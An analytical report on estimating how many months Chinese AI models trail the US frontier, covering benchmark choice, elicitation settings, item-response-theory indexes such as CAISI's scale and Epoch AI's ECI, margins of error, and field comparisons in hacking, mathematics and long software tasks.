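A developer can raise a score without seeing the questions, by training its model on similar tasks or by choosing which version to submit. Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In 2025, according to Stanford HAI, critics accused Meta of using special variants of its Llama 4 model to climb Arena's rankings, and of possibly training on benchmark questions. Meta disputed this. Singh and colleagues, also cited by Stanford HAI, found that training on extra Arena-style data improves a model's results on tests derived from Arena. A developer with more of that data can therefore rise in Arena's rankings without making its model better at anything else.

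The choice of tests to publish has a similar effect. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) sorted the benchmarks by subject and found that 24 tested vision or agentic work. None tested cybersecurity, biology, serious mathematics or the handling of very long documents. Moonshot left out FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which early results from Epoch AI put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old.

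Even the combined indexes disagreed about K3. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's ECI. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which are close to what Moonshot had emphasised, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 prefers the ECI because it accounts for each test's difficulty, and regards the other index as a guide to everyday usefulness. That seems right, but scaling01 calculated K3's ECI score from the few results then available, and it could have moved by several points as more came in.

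### Effort, prompts and budgets

A model's score also depends on how hard the evaluator tries to get a good performance out of it, an effort researchers call elicitation. The evaluator decides what instructions to give, how long the model may think, which tools it may use and how many attempts it gets.

The effects can be larger than the gaps between countries. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured 63% for GPT-5 in its December 2025 report, while Stanford HAI gives about 73% for the same model. That 10-point difference is larger than the 7-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be low, which it thinks is probably due to its instructions, the software around the model and its token limit. A reader who took the Chinese score from CAISI and the American one from OpenAI would overestimate the US lead.

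The choice of prompt can also affect scores. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, it used the company's recommended mathematics prompt, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without the prompt. With it, GLM-5.2 was within two points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. An evaluator who didn't use the recommended prompt would have reported a gap caused mostly by its absence.

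On agentic tasks, CAISI gives every model the same token budget, such as one million weighted tokens for each PortBench task. The weighting counts output tokens in full and input tokens for much less. This is a fair way to measure what a model can do with a fixed amount of text, but a model that reasons at length may run out of tokens on a problem it would eventually have solved. Someone worried about an attacker with plenty of money and time would also want results with a larger budget.

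Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. For the capability tests in its July report, CAISI tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that they would refuse fewer tasks. This is the right choice for measuring how far US developers have got. The public versions have these safeguards on, so ordinary users may see a smaller US lead on sensitive tasks than CAISI measured.

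### Evaluators who test old models

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched for academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, programming, education and science. It found 18,574, and compared the models in 12,668 of them with the best model available at the time of testing. The median paper's best model was 10.45 ECI points below the frontier, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The median gap is larger than the US lead over China at the end of 2025, so a study that tests an outdated American model against a current Chinese one could easily find no US lead.

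The median of 10.45 points is probably too high. Most papers do not state when the researchers ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that stated the date and tested models with an ECI score, the median distance was only 3.52 points. Researchers who reported their test dates may also have been more careful in other ways, so the typical distance could lie between 3.52 and 10.45 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also did not rerun any of the studies, and some of the findings might be the same with a newer model.

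The papers leave out information that readers need. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers had tested particular models.

Government evaluations go out of date quickly too. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking compared it with GPT-5 and Opus 4. By the time CAISI published it on 12 December 2025, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro. The scores were still useful, but the gap between Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 no longer showed how far Kimi was behind the frontier.

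### Why a percentage is not a measure of time

Stanford HAI reported that the gap between US and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the best US model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, where Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score.

This percentage means very little, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the models and their ranking would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. Only the difference in points matters. Arena's scale works like the Elo ratings in chess, so a lead of 39 points means that voters should prefer the US model slightly more than half the time:

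1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>−39/400</sup>) = 56%

In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 174 points, or 15.2%. This lead is larger than the percentage makes it look, because it corresponds to winning 73% of the votes.

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes another percentage estimate of the US lead over China. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily reported that the gap had fallen from 15% early in the year to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The Chinese news site 观察者网 gave the scores in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). They come from LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles, on which DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4.

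LiveBench scores have a meaningful zero, but the percentage gap between two models still depends on how it is calculated, so a writer can choose the figure that suits the argument. DeepSeek's score was 3% lower than Anthropic's, while its shortfall from a perfect score was 14% larger (18.9 points against 16.6).

Percentages from different scales cannot form a series. Putting Stanford's 2.7% for March next to Bloomberg's 9% for May would suggest that the US lead had more than tripled in two months. Different scales can also disagree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Bloomberg's gap shrank between the start of the year and May, but CAISI's chart that month showed the gap growing over time, as Brand and Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*.

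To get from a score to a time, one also needs to know how fast scores on that test were rising. The LiveBench gap was 2.3 points. CAISI's December 2025 results for R1, released in January 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, show how long 2.3 points took on four other tests, if progress between the two models was steady:

| Benchmark | R1 | GPT-5 | Rise (points) | Time to gain 2.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
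| MMLU-Pro | 87.5% | 89.8% | 2.3 | 6½ months |
| GPQA | 72.6% | 86.9% | 14.3 | 1 month |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.9% | 33.6 | 2 weeks |
| Cybench | 16.7% | 73.5% | 56.8 | 8 days |

A gap of 2.3 points could therefore mean a week or half a year. The China Daily article that reported the 3 percent figure also included an estimate by Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, that China was two to three months behind. He may be right, but the percentage supports his estimate no more than it supports CAISI's estimate of eight months.

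### Checking a published comparison

- Who chose the tests, and did they choose them before they saw the results?
- Were the questions public? If a model does much worse on a private test, do weaker models from the other country do much worse too?
- How close are the best models to a perfect score? If they are all above about 95%, the test says little about who is ahead.
- How many questions are there, and is the gap larger than the margin of error?
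- Did one evaluator test all the models, with the settings their developers recommend and the same budget?
- Which versions did the evaluator test, on what date, and had either country already released something better?
- If the gap is a percentage, what are the two scores behind it, and how long did the leader take to get from the lower one to the higher one?
- What does the evaluator stand to gain, and has it ever published a result that went against its own interest?

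## Turning scores into months

To express a lead in months, an analyst needs a common scale for the models and a record of when the frontier passed each point on it. CAISI and Epoch AI both build their scales with item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. If one student takes an easy exam and another takes a hard one, their marks are not directly comparable. IRT solves this by estimating the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. For CAISI, AI models are the students and benchmark tasks are the questions.

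### CAISI's formula

CAISI uses the simplest version of IRT, in which a task has only one property, its difficulty. In NIST's notation, the probability p that a model solves a task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

- θ (theta) is the model's capability.
- δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, on the same scale.
- σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

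A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The chance is 88% if the model's capability is 2 above the task's difficulty, and 12% if it is 2 below.

Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer tries different values until the formula matches the models' actual successes and failures as closely as possible. For its chart of the US and Chinese frontiers, CAISI did this with 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks. For example, CAISI gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro only some of the 285 hacking challenges in CTF-Archive-Diamond and used IRT to estimate that it would score 32% on the whole set.

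### From points to odds

Under this formula, the odds that a model solves a task are e<sup>θ − δ</sup>. When an analyst divides one model's odds by another's, the difficulty cancels out, so the stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task. CAISI stretches the scale so that 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, which gives

3<sup>(1260 − 800) ÷ 200</sup> = 3<sup>2.3</sup> ≈ 12.5

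GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were therefore about 12.5 times V4's. In its July report on GLM-5.2, CAISI describes the scale as a tenfold increase in odds for every 400 points, which would make the ratio about 14. The two ratios differ only because of rounding, since tripling the odds twice multiplies them by 9 rather than 10.

How much this advantage adds to the chance of success depends on the task:

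| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 points |

The ratio applies to single tasks, so it will usually look smaller in a benchmark's overall score. Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, on which V4's odds of success are 1 to 100, 1 to 1 and 100 to 1. V4 would average 50%. With odds 12.5 times as high on each task, GPT-5.5 would average 68%, and its overall odds would be only about twice V4's. Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks in this way. On PortBench, where V4 did badly, the ratio was about 4.5.

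The formula also assumes that a stronger model is stronger by the same factor in every subject. V4 was close to GPT-5.5 in science and far behind in abstract reasoning, so 12.5 is a compromise between subjects and may not be right for any of them.

### What Epoch AI's index adds

Epoch AI's ECI uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and it gives each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. In the same notation, with α (alpha) for the slope, a model's expected score is

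σ(α(θ − δ))

A benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50% on it. The slope, as scaling01 explains, is how sensitive the benchmark is to changes in capability. If two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.1 and the other 0.3, a model at 150 would score 50% on both. A model at 157 would score 67% on the first and 89% on the second. An index that simply averaged percentages would treat the second gain as more than twice as large, even though both gains reflect the same increase in capability.

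The slope makes the model more realistic, but it adds parameters to estimate, and a point on the ECI no longer multiplies the odds by the same amount on every benchmark. CAISI chose the version without slopes because it was simple and predicted results well.

The ECI has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150 points, and places every other model relative to those two. Using scores from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has recently risen by about 14 points a year.

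### Three ways to convert points into time

Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, shows how the conversion works. These are its September score and those of the US models that set a new record in the months before it:

| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 |
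| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 |

**Neighbouring models.** K3 is better than GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out 161 days earlier, and worse than GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 133 days earlier. The lag is therefore between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

K3's score is 48% of the way from GPT-5.3 Codex's score to GPT-5.4 Pro's. If the frontier had moved steadily between the two releases, it would have reached K3's level on about 18 February. This interpolation gives a lag of 4.9 months.

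**Trend lines.** Epoch AI fits a straight line through the scores of every record-setting model since September 2024. The line reaches 157.33 on about 10 February, which gives a lag of 5.1 months.

The three methods agree well here because K3's neighbours came out only four weeks apart and were both close to the line. When releases are further apart, the neighbours may give a range too wide to be useful. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they treat both countries the same way and show whether the lag is growing, but admits that they can hide a real change of pace.

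Epoch AI found such a change in April 2024, when growth in the best ECI score sped up by about 90%. Its later analysis puts progress at 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 points a year for the frontier since the first reasoning models came out. A single trend line fitted to the whole period would therefore give the wrong rate both before and after the change. A 7-point gap is worth 14 months at the slower rate and six months at the faster one.

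One uncertain score can also change the slope of a trend line. scaling01 calculated that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year with Claude Mythos Preview included and 18 without it.

Government evaluators commonly use the neighbour method. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) describes AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 came closest in cyber tests to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

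The two main scales sometimes agree closely. In Epoch AI's September data, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150, so its lag at release was at least eight and a half months. CAISI had also matched V4 with GPT-5, using different benchmarks and a different formula.

### The first estimates for Kimi K3

scaling01's July analysis of K3 used a preliminary ECI score of 155.53, based partly on Moonshot's own results. It also used the Artificial Analysis index, a weighted average of nine evaluations.

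| Measure | ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, neighbouring models | 4.4–5.3 months | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Lag, interpolated | 5.3 months | 1.5 months |
| Lag, trend lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |
| Forward gap to Mythos Preview | 11 months | not estimated |

The trend-line figures compare a line for China with a line for the United States. K3 is only one of the points used to fit the Chinese line, so a single strong release doesn't change the result much. On both indexes, the trend gives a longer lag than K3's own score does. Either K3 was an unusually good model by Chinese standards or Chinese progress had sped up, and one release isn't enough to tell which.

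To estimate the forward gap, scaling01 asked when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners on 7 April 2026. Epoch AI had not scored the model, so scaling01 took the score Anthropic had published on its own version of the index and converted it to 161 points on Epoch AI's scale. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview. The forward gap is much longer than the lag because Mythos Preview scored well above any earlier US release, and because the Chinese trend line was not catching up with the American one.

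scaling01's 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in the Chinese line. It treats Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161, although scaling01's own interval for that score is 158 to 166. Lines for single companies gave earlier dates. Moonshot would reach the level in late December 2026, after 8.6 months, and Z.ai about a week later. Even these dates might be too late, because by October AISI had found Moonshot's K3.1 Pro about level with the newer Mythos 5, though only on simulated cyberattacks.

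### Why the two indexes disagree about K3

A six-week lag and a five-month lag would call for very different policies, so the source of the difference matters.

One cause is the choice of tests. The Artificial Analysis index favours the agent and programming tasks that K3 was good at, while the preliminary ECI score also drew on very hard mathematics. The two indexes usually agree well enough that scaling01 could predict one from the other. K3's result on the Artificial Analysis index implied an ECI score of 158.3, but the preliminary score was 2.8 points lower, a difference that represents more than two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Neither score reflects K3's cyberattack ability, which NIST reported was significantly below that of the best US models.

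This explanation has weakened since July. As more results came in, K3's ECI score rose to 157.3, only a point below the prediction. Even a score of 158.3 would have left K3 just behind GPT-5.4 Pro, and its lag would still have been more than four months.

The larger cause is that the indexes disagree about the American models. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 scored 57, behind Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The record-setting models closest to K3 in score were Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which had come out 49 and 37 days before it. K3 is also close to Opus 4.8 on the ECI, where Opus 4.8 has 157.7 points. But Opus 4.8 did not set an ECI record when it came out in May, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already passed that score in March.

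The estimate therefore depends heavily on OpenAI's "Pro" models, expensive versions that use more computing power for each answer. Without them, the first US model above K3 on the ECI would be the ordinary GPT-5.5, from 23 April, and the range from neighbouring models would be 2.8 to 4.4 months instead of 4.4 to 5.3. The Pro models should count in a measure of what US companies were able to build, but readers interested in what most customers were using may prefer to leave them out.

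If current trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. scaling01 suspects that Chinese developers are training for the kinds of public test that the Artificial Analysis index rewards, but also lists more flattering explanations, such as that it is easier to follow known methods than to discover new ones.

### Epoch AI's estimates since 2023

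Epoch AI has published three average lags, which people often quote side by side:

| Comparison | Period | Average gap | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models and the US frontier | 2023 to December 2025 | not given | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Open-weight models and the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 7 points | 3 months |
| Open-weight models and the closed frontier | January to May 2026 | 8 points | 4 months |

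Chinese models were seven months behind while open-weight models were only three months behind, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight. This is partly because some of the best open-weight models were American. Epoch AI notes in its October 2025 analysis that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, so the open-weight lag was zero for a few weeks.

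The estimates also used different rules for deciding when a model had caught up. For the comparison of countries, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model on each day and measured how long it had been since the US frontier was at most one point above it. In the two open-weight estimates, a model had caught up if the older model was not significantly better, a test that is easier to pass when the scores are uncertain. For the 2026 analysis, Epoch AI refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and an open-weight model needed to score higher than the older model in only 5% of the refits. Requiring a higher score outright would have raised the average lag from four months to six.

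The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. The October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, and four months is well within its 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI also changed its method, from averaging over score levels in October 2025 to averaging over days in 2026, and the two methods can give different results for the same models.

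The country estimate stops in December 2025, but the September 2026 scores are enough to extend it. With the same one-point rule, Chinese models were about six months behind on average from 1 January to 1 September 2026, slightly less than the earlier average of seven. The lag ranged from 4.4 to 7.7 months and depended heavily on when models were released. On 15 July, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was 7.1 months. The next day Moonshot released K3, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September it had grown to 5.9 months because no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had beaten K3.

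### How eight points can equal four months

At 14 points a year, the frontier should need almost seven months to gain 8 points, but Epoch AI's average lag for 2026 was only four months. The lenient rule for catching up explains about two months of the difference. Most of the rest comes from how the frontier moves.

The frontier advances in jumps, which immediately widen the gap in points but not the lag in time. On 22 April 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, had 151.0 points and the best closed model, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 158.55, a gap of 7.6 points. The lag was 155 days, the time since Gemini 3 Pro had become the first model to reach K2.6's level. The next day, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.71 points. The gap rose to 10.7 points, but the lag only rose to 156 days, because the new release didn't change the date when the frontier had passed 151 points.

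Several jumps close together have a larger effect. Until 17 November 2025, the record was GPT-5 Pro's 150.3 points. Four record-setting releases then raised it to 158.55 by 5 March 2026, a gain of 8 points in three and a half months, twice the frontier's usual pace. A follower that passed GPT-5 Pro's score on 5 March would have been 8 points behind the frontier but only three and a half months behind in time.

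The lag can therefore look reassuringly short just after the leader has sped up. If the follower does not speed up as well, the lag will lengthen over the following months as the follower works through the points the leader gained. An analyst can anticipate this by comparing the score gap with the lag. A gap that is large for its lag suggests that the leader has recently sped up, and a small gap with a long lag suggests that the leader has slowed down.

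### Margins of error

A narrow interval in points can be a wide one in months. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7 points. On the trend line, the lower score corresponds to a lag of 7.3 months and the higher one to 3.1 months. A headline lag of "five months" could be wrong by about two months in either direction.

CAISI's intervals look much tighter. It gives V4's score as 800, plus or minus 28. V4 was about level with GPT-5, so the US frontier had gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that pace, 28 points is about two weeks of progress. But this margin takes CAISI's set of benchmarks as given, and the choice of benchmarks can change the estimated lag by far more than two weeks. DeepSeek's choice had produced a lag of two months instead of eight.

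One model can be ahead of another even if their intervals overlap, because the errors in their scores may be shared. If an unusual set of benchmarks makes all models look better, both scores rise and the difference between them hardly changes. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI therefore compares the two models within each resample and counts how often each one scores higher.

### Revised scores

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so old models' scores keep changing. The original scores for the end of 2025 put Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, 8.7 points ahead of Qwen3-Max, the best Chinese model. By September 2026, the revised scores for the same date put GPT-5.2 Pro first overall and DeepSeek-V3.2 first among Chinese models, but the gap was almost the same, at 8.6 points.

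The lag was less stable. The original estimate of eight and a half months ran from the release of o3, which scored 1.5 points above the best Chinese model. In the revised data, the gap is only 0.6 points. Epoch AI's rule treats a difference of less than one point as a tie, so China now counts as having caught up with o3. The lag therefore runs from the next record, set by o3-pro in June, and is 6.7 months. A revision of about a point shortened the estimate by almost two months without any new model release.

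For this reason, an analyst should only compare scores from the same version of the index. Claude Opus 4 had 138.3 points in October 2025 and has 143.0 now. Comparing its old score with a Chinese model's new one would overstate China's position by almost five points, or four months.

### Which date counts as the release

The lag also depends on whether it is measured from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 and published results for it on 20 December 2024, but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Epoch AI's data contain both dates. With the original scores, China's lag at the end of 2025 was eight and a half months measured from the release and more than twelve months measured from the announcement.

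Mythos Preview raises the same problem. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the partners did, although scaling01 warns that the two versions may have differed. Counting from February would lengthen the forward gap from 11 months to more than 12. Nobody outside the companies knows the equivalent dates for most other models, so scaling01 used public release dates throughout. Comparing release dates is fair only if US and Chinese developers hold their models back for about the same time. If US companies test theirs for longer before release, the published lags are too short.

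## Comparing countries field by field

CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was eight months behind overall, but the model was nearly level in school mathematics and far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning. A bank that wants to know how soon attackers will have a stronger model needs the lag for hacking, which may be quite different from the overall lag.

### Hacking

Hacking is the best-measured field because the British and American governments run their own tests of it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

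AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. A technically minded beginner could usually do the easiest 18, while the hardest eight normally require someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second was a set of cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In December, AISI added results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on three newer ranges with stronger security.

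| Test | Chinese model | American model at a similar level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4 Pro | none (below Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | over 7 months |
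| Three newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4 months |

In July, both Chinese models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. One likely reason is that small weaknesses compound over many steps. Suppose one model completes each step 98% of the time and another 95% of the time. The stronger model would complete 32 steps in a row 52% of the time, and the weaker one only 19%. AISI could not tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. It also had far fewer ranges than short tasks, so it considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence than the four-month one.

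A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, also in July, made the gap look much wider. The models had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. According to NIST, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading US models reached between steps 28 and 29.

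A 44-point gap is consistent with a lag of a few months because progress at the frontier had just sped up. In April, two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. Opus 4.6, the closest match to GLM-5.2 on the short tasks, came out before those jumps.

The lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack in The Last Ones, in April, and K3 completed it in July, so the time between first successes was about three months. But K3 was still much less reliable. It succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven.

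AISI had warned in July that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of April. The December results suggest that they did. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed three of ten attempts on a range called Doing Life, and Mythos 5 completed two of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and from 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. Calling the two models "comparable" is fair, but ten attempts each are too few to rule out a real difference in either direction.

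By then, the most capable models were ahead of both K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5, neither of which could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week earlier, reports that those two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI thinks the gap between open-weight and closed models has "broadly held" since July. How long it takes an open-weight model to solve Zero Energy will be a good check on that view.

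Blocked answers to hacking requests may have slowed Chinese developers down, but they do not seem to have been the main obstacle. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested them as an explanation for K3's poor results in July. If Moonshot had trained K3 partly on the answers of American models, K3 would have learned little about hacking from them, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, offers some support for this. It uses outside data to put the general lag of open models at four to eight months, somewhat shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured for hacking at about the same time. However, DeepSeek's V4 trailed GPT-5.5 almost as far in abstract reasoning and in rewriting programs, where such filters would not have interfered, as it did in hacking. Moonshot also needed only three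 months after K3 to produce a model that matched the June frontier.

K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks. The evaluators switch off the American models' safeguards for testing, but the public versions still have them. For an attacker without special access, the American lead is therefore smaller than four months and may not exist.

### Hard mathematics

Chinese models did almost as well as American ones on the school mathematics competitions in CAISI's tests, but not on research-level problems. Aigazine reported in early 2026 that Chinese open-weight models, including versions of Qwen and Kimi, were about seven months behind the frontier on the first three levels of Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. The gap grew as the problems got harder.

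Kimi K3's first FrontierMath results in July were consistent with this. They put the model at least seven months behind, compared with about five months on the ECI. An analyst who used the ECI to estimate China's position in mathematical research would therefore have overestimated it.

Neither result is recent enough to show where the countries stand now. The frontier in mathematics has moved very quickly since July, and Moonshot has released a stronger model.

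### Long software tasks

METR, an American non-profit, estimates an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so METR pays skilled people to do a set of software tasks and records their times. When a model with a two-hour horizon completes a two-hour task, it usually takes much less than two hours.

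METR's most detailed comparison of Chinese and American models dates from June 2025. These are the results from METR that matter most for the lag:

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 22 October 2024 | 29 minutes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 27 minutes |
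| OpenAI o3 | 16 April 2025 | 92 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 31 minutes |

The original R1's time horizon falls between those of o1-preview and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it was three to four months behind the American frontier when it came out. The May version, R1-0528, falls between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, so it was about six to seven months behind. DeepSeek's horizon had grown by only four minutes in four months, while the American frontier's had more than doubled.

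The increase in the lag is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. METR's interval is 13 to 64 minutes for R1-0528 and 46 to 169 minutes for o3. METR also spent only about one working day finding a good setup for each Chinese model, less than it had spent on some earlier models, so it may have underestimated the Chinese models.

There is little newer evidence. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists one more Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which METR added in November 2025. By May 2026 METR had added eight more American models and no more Chinese ones. The test was also running out of hard tasks by then, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that the abilities most useful for AI research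 are also getting harder to measure. Anyone who quotes a time-horizon gap between the two countries today is probably using results more than a year old.

A pseudonymous forum writer, louismegatron, argues that the gap matters less than it seems, because a cheap Chinese model can simply try twice. If a model solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

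1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A second attempt helps only on tasks that a model sometimes solves. METR found that on tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If a Chinese model had the same pattern on tasks that were similarly hard for it, a second attempt would raise its overall success rate from 50% to about 58%, not to the 75% expected if it had a 50% chance on every task. Someone would also have to work out which of the two attempts was right.

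### Where Chinese developers lead

China's clearest lead is in open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led by almost three months.

A year earlier the Chinese lead was less consistent. In CAISI's December 2025 tests, published by NIST, Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss by 14 points on fixing software and by 4 on general knowledge. Kimi was 8 points ahead on one hacking test and 10 points behind on the other.

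This lead exists largely because American companies keep their best models closed. OpenAI or Anthropic could overtake every Chinese open-weight model in a day by publishing the weights of a model it already sells. The lead still matters to people who want to run a strong model on their own machines, and to defenders who worry about what attackers can download. But it shows little about which country is better at building models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) notes that K3.1 Pro was still 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on Artificial Analysis's index.

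Chinese developers also charge much less. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 did not get as far as the others, so the runs are not equivalent. The short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4 both solved every time allow a fairer comparison. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much.

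A Chinese model has also come first in web design. One day after Kimi K3's release, it ranked above every other model on WebDev Arena, including Claude Fable 5, according to scaling01. The ranking reflects how appealing the models' web pages were, which is only a small part of software development. At the time, K3 was well behind in hacking and hard mathematics.

The main indexes, the ECI and CAISI's scale, are built for language models, so a country could be far ahead in robotics or video generation without scoring any higher on either.

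### France, Britain and other countries

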